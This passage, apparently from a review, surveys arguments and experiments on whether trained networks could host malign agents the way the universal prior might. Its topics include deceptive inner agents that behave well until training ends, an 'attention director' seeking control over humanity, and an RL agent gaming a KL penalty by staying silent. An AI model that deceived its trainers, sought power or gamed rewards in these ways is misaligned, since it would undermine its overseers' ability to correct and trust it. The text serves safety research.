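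They suspect that a general inductor is the simplest way for a model to represent its camera. A physical camera needs extra information about which processes count. A model could supply this simply by being a deceptive agent that works out during use which interpretation would bring it the most power. Such an agent also has to represent its own goal, so it isn't clear which kind of model would be simpler overall. They suggest collecting training data as simply as possible, so that the physical camera takes less information to describe. They doubt that theory can settle which representation a network learns, and expect that people will have to examine the network's internals.

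## Arguments over whether trained networks resemble the ideal predictor

Steiner concluded from his estimates that a single important use of the universal predictor would be unsafe. But he thought this does not matter for AI safety. He thought a neural network lacks the computing power the argument needs, and that any agents inside a network would be there for a different reason. Other writers have argued that such an agent would know too little about its situation to be dangerous, and that training would tend to remove it.

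### Computing power

Nobody is running the universe in which Steiner's "Team Manipulation" lives or acting on its messages. People approximate the universal predictor with methods such as gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making small adjustments to their parameters. Steiner argued that a network of fixed size can't simulate a universe, and that it is unaffected by anything it can't simulate.

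Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe how limited computation changes the way a predictor weights theories. The equations of quantum physics are short, but nobody can work out exactly what they imply for a large molecule. A predictor with limited computation would therefore underestimate how well they fit the data and give more weight to theories from chemistry, which are less general but easier to compute with. For larger systems, it would give more weight to theories from biology. A theory that predicts a camera feed by working through another universe's entire history would be at a far greater disadvantage than quantum physics.

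Kosoy, Matolcsi and Nardo hold that a predictor can go wrong by reasoning about simulators without running them. Steiner thought this would be hard even in theory, because working out what the manipulators would do requires running their program, along with every other program of similar length and running time. A commenter asked why an AI that expects simple things couldn't estimate what the manipulators would probably do. Steiner replied that the inhabitants of a simple universe needn't have simple desires, and gave humans as an example. It is also hard to tell which output would serve those desires, since most outputs are strings of bits with no clear long-term effect. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bomb that could destroy the universe and was rigged to explode if the predictor printed a 1. The manipulators would then perhaps make it print a 0, unless they thought the explosion would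 be funny or were competing with other universes.

Suppose a predictor would normally give an event a 10% chance, but assigns a 40% probability to simulators controlling what it will observe. If it considers them equally likely to want either outcome, its forecast rises to 26%. If it puts the chance that they want it to observe the event at 90%, the forecast rises to 42%. Uncertainty about what the simulators want makes the forecast less accurate, but doesn't steer it towards their goals. Steiner's reply is therefore weakest for decisions like the bomb or Matolcsi's war, where a rough guess about their wishes may be enough. The predictor would still need a reason to give the simulators 40%. In Christiano's argument, their program gains weight by matching the data, but a network that can't run the program has no way to test it against the data.

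### Why there would be agents at all

Steiner accepted that large networks might contain "inner optimizers", parts that search for ways to achieve some goal. He thought this resembles the problem with the universal prior only on the surface. Agents appear in the prior because a program runs a whole world for long enough for intelligent life to evolve, and they matter because their world has enough computing power to simulate others. In a network, agents would appear because pursuing goals is a good way to solve problems, so we learn little about one case by studying the other.

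If Steiner is right, a malign universal prior doesn't imply that networks are malign, and flaws in Christiano's 2016 argument don't imply that networks are any safer. Steiner's objection doesn't affect Christiano's 2020 argument about priors or Hubinger's argument about search, because both already rely on agents being useful. The two cases also share the difficulty that past accuracy doesn't show why something predicts correctly.

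*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* answers Christiano's 2016 post with what it calls a double penalty. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain its data through causes and effects and favour short explanations. Adding an agent to an explanation takes extra bits, which reduce the explanation's weight. The agent would also use computation that the system needs for its predictions, so planning a takeover would make those predictions less accurate.

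The penalty for extra bits doesn't apply to Christiano's original argument, in which agents evolve without the program describing them. It makes more sense for a system that can't simulate universes, because an agent would then have to be written into the explanation. The penalty for extra computation applies to ordinary networks too, unless the agent's planning also improves the predictions, which is the case Christiano had in mind in 2020. The paper itself calls for more research on this threat.

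Predicting people may require an ability to plan, because people plan. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, said that a system which can simulate a human's means-end reasoning must itself be able to do such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter respond to the further claim that this planning ability would seek control over humans. They point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a description of what those actions do, and that it produces only a plan. If the task is to manufacture computers using a keyboard, the plan might consist of emails to suppliers, but no one will make any computers unless something sends the emails. The routine could act directly only if its possible actions were to write values into the memory of the machine it runs on, and imitating human planning doesn't involve planning over those actions.

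This seems right for a model whose output nobody acts on. When people connect a language model to email and other software, the software may carry out whatever plan the model writes. That is dangerous if the model is portraying someone with bad goals, even if the network contains no separate agent with its own goals.

In 2019 David Krueger suggested that a preference for simplicity might itself produce an agent. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitation learner might adopt the simpler one and then seek control of the world to ensure success. Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to explain all its data, and a rule for acting like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few others is more complicated than a rule for always acting like a human. Even very thorough human work is also easy to distinguish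 from the work of something that takes over the world first.

### What an inner agent would know

In 2008, Yudkowsky described another way for a predictor to become dangerous. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct his argument, very good prediction requires deciding where to direct attention and what to think about. Something inside the predictor has to make these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so this "attention director" would notice an opportunity to gain that control and take it.

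Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention director can pursue its goal only if it has beliefs about what its actions do. They compare two models it might use.

| | Model N | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| What an action can affect | The current computation, until it finishes | The computation and the Earth |
| Knowledge of the Earth | Needed, to predict people | Needed, to predict people |
| A rule for how each possible action changes the Earth | Not needed | Needed |
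| Fit with past experience | Good | Good |

Suppose a network is predicting the next word of a doctor's note, and the attention director must choose whether to look again at the drug's name or at the patient's age. In Model N, the choice matters only because it affects the accuracy of the prediction. In Model M, it also changes the state of a computer in a data centre, which could affect the people and machines around it.

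Model N fits past experience because engineers build computers to follow their programs whatever happens outside. A computation could in principle affect the outside world before it finished, perhaps by straining the hardware in some unusual way, but this is very unlikely to have happened by accident. An attention director that used Model N would have no reason to try to cause such an effect for the first time. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to pay little attention to a model when a much simpler one fits equally well.

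One objection is that Model M adds nothing, because the attention director already has to represent the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that choosing an action requires comparing it with actions the agent won't take, and a description of the Earth as it is includes only the action the agent does take. To evaluate the others, Model M has to change its description of the Earth so that the state of one particular computer matches each action in turn. The laws of physics don't provide the rule for making this change, so the model has to contain it as an extra part.

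Kosoy thought a similar separation between a predictor and its world was dangerous because it makes simulators an attractive explanation for the predictor's observations. Cohen and Hutter argued that an agent that doesn't treat its actions as part of the world has no reason to interfere with the world. Both could be right, because Kosoy's argument is about where observations come from, while Cohen and Hutter's is about what actions do. An attention director that used Model N would not try to take over the Earth, but the predictor around it could still come to favor explanations that involve simulators.

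The argument looks less secure when text describes the model's own deployment. To predict articles about AI, or records of its own conversations, a network has to learn that computers run language models and that people act on the output. It also has to learn what would happen if a model wrote something else, because people write about that too. Much of the extra part that Model M needs would then already be in the network. If M takes 200 more bits than N when the link has to be built from nothing, it might take only 15 when the network can reuse something it already represents. (Cohen and Hutter don't estimate the difference, and these figures are only illustrative.)

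Even so, Model N would continue to fit, because people read the output only after the computation has finished. An attention director that cared only about the current prediction would gain nothing from Model M even if it believed it. The danger requires both knowledge of the outside world and a goal that extends beyond the current computation. Cohen and Hutter argue that there is no reason to expect training to produce such a goal, since the goal doesn't help the network predict.

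*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* addresses the problem of self-describing text. Its Scientist AI would keep no memory of earlier questions, but a hidden agent could still try to work out its situation from the current question. The paper suggests leaving out any reference to the AI or, where that is impossible, asking what would happen if the AI had no connection to the outside world. This might work for a question about chemistry, but leaving out the AI would be difficult for an assistant that manages someone's email or edits its own software.

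A network might also infer from the text that an AI is writing it. Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story about an AI takeover suggested that an imitator could treat its recent actions as the beginning of a superintelligence's life story, and continue that story. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if someone deliberately set up such a story, because the better explanation of the training data is that humans wrote it. They add that a human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works, so an accurate imitation of that author couldn't either. But once a model has written part of a conversation, the text does have an AI author, and a good predictor should account for that.

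Cohen and Hutter limit their case to systems trained to imitate. They consider reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn rewards, much more dangerous, especially in agents that plan over long periods. In such training, the system's actions often change what it observes next, so Model N wouldn't fit its experience. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents penalized for departing too far from a purely predictive model. The argument from Models N and M therefore covers the predictive model that developers start from, but not the finished system.

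### One network in place of many programs

The universal predictor combines the forecasts of many programs. Training produces a single network of fixed size, but that network can learn to behave like a combination of many hypotheses, so the two differ less than they seem to.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, begin with a known result about this. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source ν, which training picks with probability w(ν). The lowest possible average log loss belongs to the mixture

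ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

where the sum runs over all the sources. If half the training sequences are fair coin tosses and the other half are all heads, then after three heads the mixture gives the all-heads source a weight of 8/9 and predicts another head with a probability of 94%. A network that has learned this task perfectly does the same. Its parameters stay fixed, but the sequence it reads changes how it continues.

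Each source's weight in this mixture depends on how often it appears in training, not directly on program length. For a language model, the sources are mostly people and organisations, so even a perfect mixture would give no special weight to civilisations in other universes. Program length would matter if researchers generated the training data with random programs, as some have proposed. It could also matter through the network's inductive bias, in situations where the training data don't determine the prediction.

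A trained network only approximates the mixture, and Li and Teng calculate how much error this can add. Let η be the network's extra log loss in bits, averaged over the training sources. On data from a source of weight w, the mixture's total error is at most about log(1/w), but the network's can be larger by about η/w. They prove that no better guarantee is possible in general. The extra error is only about η when sources are weighted by how often they appear in training, so a network can do very well on typical tests and very badly in a rare situation.

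Their proof constructs such a network. For example, the network might treat the 10,000 bits after a particular opening stretch of text as coin tosses, where that opening has a probability of one in a million. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening occurs only one time in a million, so the average loss rises by at most a hundredth of a bit. A thousand confident errors after the same opening, each giving the true outcome a probability of about one in a thousand, would also raise the average loss by no more than about a hundredth of a bit.

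The ideal predictor has no such freedom, because the agents in its hypotheses can do only as much damage as their starting lead allows. A low average loss sets no comparable limit on a network's mistakes in rare situations, and after deployment those mistakes don't change its parameters unless someone trains it again. Li and Teng's result means that a good average score can't rule out deception, though it doesn't make deception likely, and their example contains no agents. As a remedy, they suggest training on more examples of rare but important situations. If the opening text appeared a thousand times as often, the same average loss would allow only ten predictions no better than coin tosses, instead of 10,000.

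Lucius Bushnaq, who researches the theory of neural networks, defends a closer resemblance to Solomonoff's scheme. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* he argues that training a network may favor simpler functions in the same way, even though it doesn't compare programs of different lengths. Suppose every program has 100 bits and equal weight. A function that needs only 30 bits leaves 70 free, so 2^70 programs compute it. A function that needs 40 bits leaves 60 free, so 2^60 programs compute it. The simpler function gets 2^10 times the weight, exactly as it would under the universal prior. In a network, parameter settings would take the place of programs.

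In *Proof idea*, a sketch from February 2025, Bushnaq suggested that it might be possible to prove that Bayesian learning on common kinds of network is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computation. He warned readers not to take the sketch too seriously yet. In *From SLT to AIT*, from September of that year, Bushnaq (2025) derived an upper limit on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on networks, which also holds for data unlike the training data. Bayesian learning averages over all settings of the parameters, weighted by how well they fit the data, whereas gradient descent ends with one setting, so applying these results to ordinary training requires a further argument.

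Even if that argument succeeds, the programs in Bushnaq's version have limited computation. A network could then share the universal prior's preference for simplicity without being able to run the worlds that Christiano's agents live in. This makes Steiner's point about computing power more important than the difference between a mixture and a single network. The limit on computation also does not rule out a small program that works by pursuing a goal.

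### Whether an inner agent could wait

In 2019, Hubinger and four co-authors described how an agent inside a network might survive training by deception. The agent would understand that training changes the network whenever the output is wrong, so it would give the right output until training ended and then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to imitation learners and raise two objections.

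Cohen and Hutter's objection about knowledge extends the argument for Model N. The agent would have to believe that its outputs change its parameters, that it will still exist after the change, and that it will later affect the outside world. Its task requires none of these beliefs, because it can predict just as well without considering anything after the next update. The agent also has to decide which future system counts as "itself", and they argue that it couldn't discover this from physics.

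Their other objection is that the agent couldn't protect its own parameters. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the agent only lets this part determine the output. A constant "yes" would do that equally well and would free the agent's parameters for something that improves the network's predictions, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can't prevent this change, because its only real options are to approve the imitation or interfere with it. Interfering makes the predictions worse, so training changes the agent. If it approves, training will still adjust its parameters in whatever direction improves the predictions, and a choice between two options gives it far too little control over so many adjustments.

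The agent and the imitator might share parameters, so training couldn't replace one without damaging the other. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that names the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, it will gradually lose the ability to identify artists, because further training on pictures repurposes the shared parameters. They expect an unused ability to deceive to fade in the same way. They say this gives reason for grave doubt about the deception argument but doesn't conclusively refute it, because the effect depends on the network's design.

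A program in the universal prior faces no such pressure and keeps its relative weight while it waits. This may be the most important difference between the two cases, but a waiting agent in a network would not necessarily disappear. If the agent always approves, small changes to its hidden goal don't affect the output, so the loss doesn't push the goal in any direction. Other influences would have to erode the goal, such as competition for shared parameters or a general penalty on large parameters, and these might be slow.

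An agent that does useful work would be harder to remove. Yudkowsky's attention director improves every prediction, so a constant "yes" couldn't replace it. Training could in principle keep the agent's skill and discard any reasoning about whether to cooperate, as in Christiano's smaller circuit. But Christiano couldn't prove that this is always possible, and Cohen and Hutter don't prove it for gradient descent.

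### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI proposal with these worries in mind. The predictor would estimate the probability that statements are true, given a fixed set of data. Most text would enter the data as "this author wrote this claim", so the predictor could explain people's goals and lies without learning to imitate them.

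They require consequence-invariant training, which informally means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. This rule also applies to choosing among saved versions of the predictor. Training may still teach the predictor to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own answers.

The formal definition uses shuffles of possible futures. A shuffle σ exchanges futures that have the same past and the same prior probability. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled one. Training is consequence-invariant if every step is as likely for the shuffled predictors as for the originals:

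P(σQ → σQ′) = P(Q → Q′)

Training then can't favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the released forecast, as long as this is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could pull the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. It could still pull the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they leave open.

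Ordinary training on fixed text already meets much of the informal requirement, as janus noted when explaining why GPT has no incentive to make its text more predictable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback violates the requirement because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. The requirement therefore addresses well the concern that developers might unintentionally train a predictor to steer events.

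It doesn't by itself prevent a dangerous predictor from arising by accident. For this, Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with one is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were 10^-12 and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof is short, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether both numbers are small.

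Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a chatbot's messages for harm to users' mental health. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong approvals for each user. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 makes all of them. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example does, and a hidden agent would make the errors dependent, since one mechanism could produce all 10,000. If that mechanism took 100 bits to specify, the share would be closer to one in 10^30. That is still very small, but training could raise it considerably if the same mechanism also helped the network predict. They acknowledge that C could grow through accidental links of this sort, and that nobody can calculate either number directly.

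The guarantee does not cover several other dangers, including honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, manipulated data, and agents that people build around the predictor. The proposal gives requirements for the system instead of a finished design.

Christiano's original worry is about the training target, which here is the exact result of updating a prior on the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions and expect it to give little weight to mechanisms that could sustain serious harm, but they don't compare program lengths as Christiano did. They prove that the target is consequence-invariant, but the definition is relative to the prior, so predictions from a prior that favours malign hypotheses would still meet it. They also measure danger in the theorem by the target's own estimates of harm, and they assume separately that the target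 is safe.

They reply that a target can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If an explanation involving such an agent became dominant, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain its data. The predictor would also predict that the agent would cause harm, so the surrounding software would withhold its answers. This reply is persuasive for a malicious agent in our own world, such as a deceptive AI. But Christiano's agents control the reported observations, so a hypothesis that contains them could predict that a disastrous action will turn out well, and the software would have no reason to withhold the answer. Asking for explanations might still expose them, provided the predictor can put the hypothesis into words.

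## Experiments and observations on trained predictors

The main experiments on universal prediction in trained networks test separate premises that the comparison with the ideal predictor depends on, rather than looking for malign hypotheses directly. One premise is that training can produce something like the universal predictor, and another is that networks are biased towards functions with short programs. Other work examines whether a language model might infer that an AI wrote its text, and whether a careful predictor ever rules out a sudden change in behaviour.

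### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to do what the universal predictor does. They generated programs by picking instructions at random from a seven-instruction language, ran the programs, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Data generated this way follow a computable version of the universal prior. With unlimited data and running time, and a network able to represent the answer, the universal predictor itself would score best on such data.

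They gave each program 200 memory cells, stopped it after 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. They compared five network designs at three sizes each. The designs included transformers, which GPT uses, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward.

Nobody can compute the universal predictor's loss, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated a limit it shouldn't exceed, using the length of the program behind each sequence after removing redundant instructions. All the networks beat this limit, and larger networks generally did better. But the researchers describe the limit as rather loose, so beating it doesn't show how close the networks came to the universal predictor.

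They also generated sequences in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. A known algorithm computes the best possible forecasts for these sequences exactly, and the largest transformer trained on them matched its performance. This is good evidence that a network with fixed parameters can behave like a weighted mixture of many hypotheses, although the hypotheses here were small decision trees rather than arbitrary programs.

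The networks performed less well outside their training conditions. Transformers did badly on sequences four times as long as those they had trained on, while LSTMs did better. Training on random programs also gave transformers only a small gain in accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The most important detail for the argument about agents is the limit of 1,000 steps. Updating an 8-by-8 Game of Life grid takes at least 64 steps, so a program could run the game for about 15 generations at most, which is too few for a civilization to evolve. A network that learned these data perfectly would therefore give no weight to the hypotheses Christiano worried about.

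The scores are also averages over 6,000 test sequences. If a network behaved differently on one sequence in a million, the test would have only a 0.6% chance of including such a sequence. Li and Teng prove a bound on total prediction error that grows as use departs from training. If no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error is at most about log C + Cη, up to a constant factor, where η is the network's average extra loss.

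Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, replaced the random programs with programs written by a second network. This generator earned rewards for programs whose output would push the predicting network further in the direction it had recently been learning. Although neither network trained on natural data, the predictor got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as the researchers used more computation.

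Predictors trained on programs drawn from a fixed prior that favours short programs improved much more slowly. In 164 million draws from that prior, the only recognisable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The generator produced programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for powers of 3 within its first 512 rounds of training.

These results suggest that a universal supply of programs does not, by itself, train a network very well. The generator starts near the length-based prior, and a penalty discourages it from moving far away, but its rewards shift weight towards programs that a small network can learn from. This scheme excludes programs that need an astronomical running time. The evidence comes from networks with fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues used some natural data to choose settings such as the learning rate. Bloem (2025), in *Universal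 pre-training by iterated random computation*, had already found that training on the output of random computations can help a network with later tasks.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that when language models, which learn mostly from human text, pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, this could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, also see some evidence for this in frontier systems. But they point out that fitting the training data does not determine how a network behaves on new inputs, even if random programs generated those data. The network's own inductive bias must be part of the explanation when it does well on new inputs.

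### Which kind of simplicity

A network's preference for simplicity supports the analogy with Christiano's argument only if it rewards short programs without penalising long computations.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes each function completely, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They gave a network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity K with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on repeated pieces in the string.

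The probability that the network produced a particular function fell roughly as 2^-K, where K is the function's complexity in bits. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the total probability was about the same at each level of complexity.

They then weakened the bias by choosing the starting parameters from a wider range. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly. The strongly biased networks did much better on the test half when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The weakly biased network still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but more complex functions outnumbered them so heavily that it usually produced one of those.

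Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classify images, using another measure of complexity. In the small networks, ordinary training also produced functions about as complex as their Bayesian calculation predicted. This makes Bushnaq's use of Bayesian learning to study networks more reasonable, though it doesn't establish the same match for language models.

The formula 2^-K looks the same as in the universal prior, but K here is a Lempel-Ziv measure of a function's outputs, not the length of the shortest program that produces them. The binary digits of pi, for example, have a short program but a Lempel-Ziv complexity close to that of random digits. If a direct program and a program with agents print the same data, they have the same Lempel-Ziv complexity, even if their lengths differ greatly. The experiment therefore shows a preference for regular functions, but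 gives no reason to expect a network to favour the explanation with agents.

Research on transformers often measures a function's average sensitivity, which is how much its output changes on average when one input token changes. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) explains that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity and struggle with parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any bit changes the answer, so parity is as sensitive as a function can be. The universal prior, by contrast, strongly favours parity because a very short program computes it. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that the bias towards low sensitivity can also prevent transformers from learning the true function when their training inputs are noisy.

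The closest result to a preference for short programs concerns RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers learned the shortest RASP program that fitted the training data. However, RASP's operations correspond to operations inside a transformer, so any program a given network can run must finish within a limited amount of computation. A preference for short RASP programs is therefore quite different from a preference for short programs on a machine with unlimited time.

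In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) instead connects simplicity to the amount of computation. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Under certain conditions, minimising a particular measure of parameter size is nearly equivalent to finding the smallest circuit that fits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear whether ordinary training minimises this measure. If it does, training's bias would be closer to a preference for minimal circuits, which Christiano suspected were free of malign agents, than to the universal prior.

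*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) studies description length in actual language models. In the Pythia family, it finds that how far standard methods can compress a network is closely correlated with an estimate of the network's complexity based on how the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. This helps researchers measure the complexity of a trained network, but doesn't show that training finds the network with the shortest description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes new training objectives for finding that network, and notes that earlier practical methods were not proven to reach the best compression even in the limit.

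The preference also depends on how people build and train the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that it depends particularly on the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) examines how transformers choose between simpler and more complex explanations of the data in a prompt. In one test, a transformer trained only on the more complex kind of task didn't learn to use the simpler solution. A transformer's preference for simple explanations of the data in a prompt may therefore come partly from the mix of tasks it trained on.

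Even if networks preferred short programs, a program's length would depend on what it could look up. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring description length on a machine with free access to everything the learner already knows, such as a copy of the web. This could greatly shorten the direct description of a camera on Earth. The agents' lead can't exceed the length of the direct program. For illustration, if background information shortened that program from 800 bits to 50, the lead could be at most 50 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias of networks extends to all short programs.

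### Inferring an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues included caveats about fine-tuning and replication with their example of the GPT-3.5 article that named "an AI writer" as its author. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 further after its initial training on text, so the article's ending may reflect what the model had learned to say about itself. A single transcript also can't show how often this happens, or whether the article's quality had anything to do with it.

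The transcript is now mainly of historical interest, because developers routinely train assistants to identify themselves as AI. An assistant's claim to be one is therefore weak evidence of how it infers authorship. In a better test, researchers would take a model trained only to predict text and give it documents on one subject, ranging from ordinary work to work no human is likely to produce. They would then compare the probabilities it assigns to a human byline and an AI byline. If the AI byline became more likely as the work improved, that would support the first part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument about unlikely prompts. It wouldn't show that the model predicts that the AI is malign, or that such a prediction would change the text it writes.

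### A predictor that rules little out

When developers improve a language model by reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for departing from the original predictive model is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the new model's behaviour. If the new model always does something that the original would do one time in a thousand, the penalty is about 10 bits.

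In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty may not keep the new model close to the people the original model imitates. Suppose a human teacher would never insult a student, but the original model hasn't seen enough data to be sure and gives an insult a probability of 1%. A new model that always insults the student gets a penalty of less than 7 bits. The penalty would be infinite if it compared the new model with the actual teacher.

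Their main theorem concerns an agent that stays close to a predictor based on the universal prior. The proof works like this:

1. Take any program that models the human demonstrator. Another program behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then chooses actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second program is only Δ bits longer. Most of these bits describe the event, the reward and a number used in the search for actions.
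3. All the data come from before the event, so they can't distinguish the two programs. The predictor still gives the second one at least 2^-Δ times the weight of the first, however much data it has seen.
4. An agent can therefore make the switch every time for a penalty of at most about Δ bits.

If Δ is 60, the predictor may give the switch a probability of only about 10^-18, so it would almost never make the switch by itself, whereas an agent with an allowance of 60 bits could always make it. More training data hardly helps, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

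The switch resembles the false prediction in Christiano's argument, since past accuracy is no evidence against either. But this argument assumes much less. The hypothesis that changes its behaviour can have a tiny weight, and it doesn't have to contain a civilization, because reinforcement learning provides both the goal and the pressure to find the switch.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, a strong open language model at the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher, while the original Mixtral model played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies were, as rated from 0 to 1 by a sentiment program. They capped the KL divergence over a whole 256-token conversation at either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

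With the larger allowance, 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which the rating program scored as a neutral 0.5. Blank turns are short, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. Most of the penalty came from the first few blank replies, because after those, more silence was likely under the original model too. With the smaller allowance, 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

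An allowance of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the original model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are repeatedly silent even that often, though they didn't measure the rate. If they are right, Mixtral gave this simple behaviour more probability than the human data justified. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total allowance, and with 20 nats it was more frequent. This suggests that developers should watch the total penalty, not just the average per token.

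The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can exploit simple behaviour that a predictor hasn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm the theorem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward, whereas the theorem relies on reward-seeking having a short description. The results also come from six agents, one language model and one kind of reward. A tendency to continue repeated patterns could explain why the predictor came to assign silence such a high probability, without any general preference for short programs.

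They propose measuring the penalty against the cautious imitator from Cohen's earlier work with Hutter and Nanda, which asks for help when its models disagree. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those it keeps, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An agent within 10 bits of the imitator is therefore also within 10 bits of the demonstrator. If the teacher would never insult a student, the imitator gives insults zero probability, and any agent that might insult a student has an infinite penalty. The remedy has not been tested experimentally because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently, although Cohen and colleagues think a collection of separately trained models might be a first step.

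Grau-Moya and colleagues' method could be used to test the theorem's central step more directly. Researchers could include some programs that copy a common source for 200 symbols and then depart from it. They would know how much weight the correct mixture gives to the departure, so they could check whether a trained network gives it the same weight or almost none. The test would still not involve agents, and the table shows how much of the analogy depends on steps that these studies do not settle.

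| Premise | Evidence from these studies | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A network can act as a weighted mixture of hypotheses | Grau-Moya and colleagues on small networks; Cowsik and colleagues on how the choice of programs affects learning | Mixtures that include programs with long running times |
| Training favours short programs regardless of running time | Mingard and colleagues found a preference for regular outputs; work on transformers found one for low sensitivity | Whether any such preference exists in large language models |
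| Exceptional text makes a model infer a malign AI author | One GPT-3.5 transcript, which concerns only AI authorship | The effect of quality, and the step from "AI" to "malign" |
| A predictor keeps hypotheses that would change their behaviour later | Cohen and colleagues for an ideal predictor, with indirect support from Mixtral | Whether trained networks keep them after long agreement with the data |
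| Agents inside a network predict well for their own reasons and survive training | None | The whole premise |
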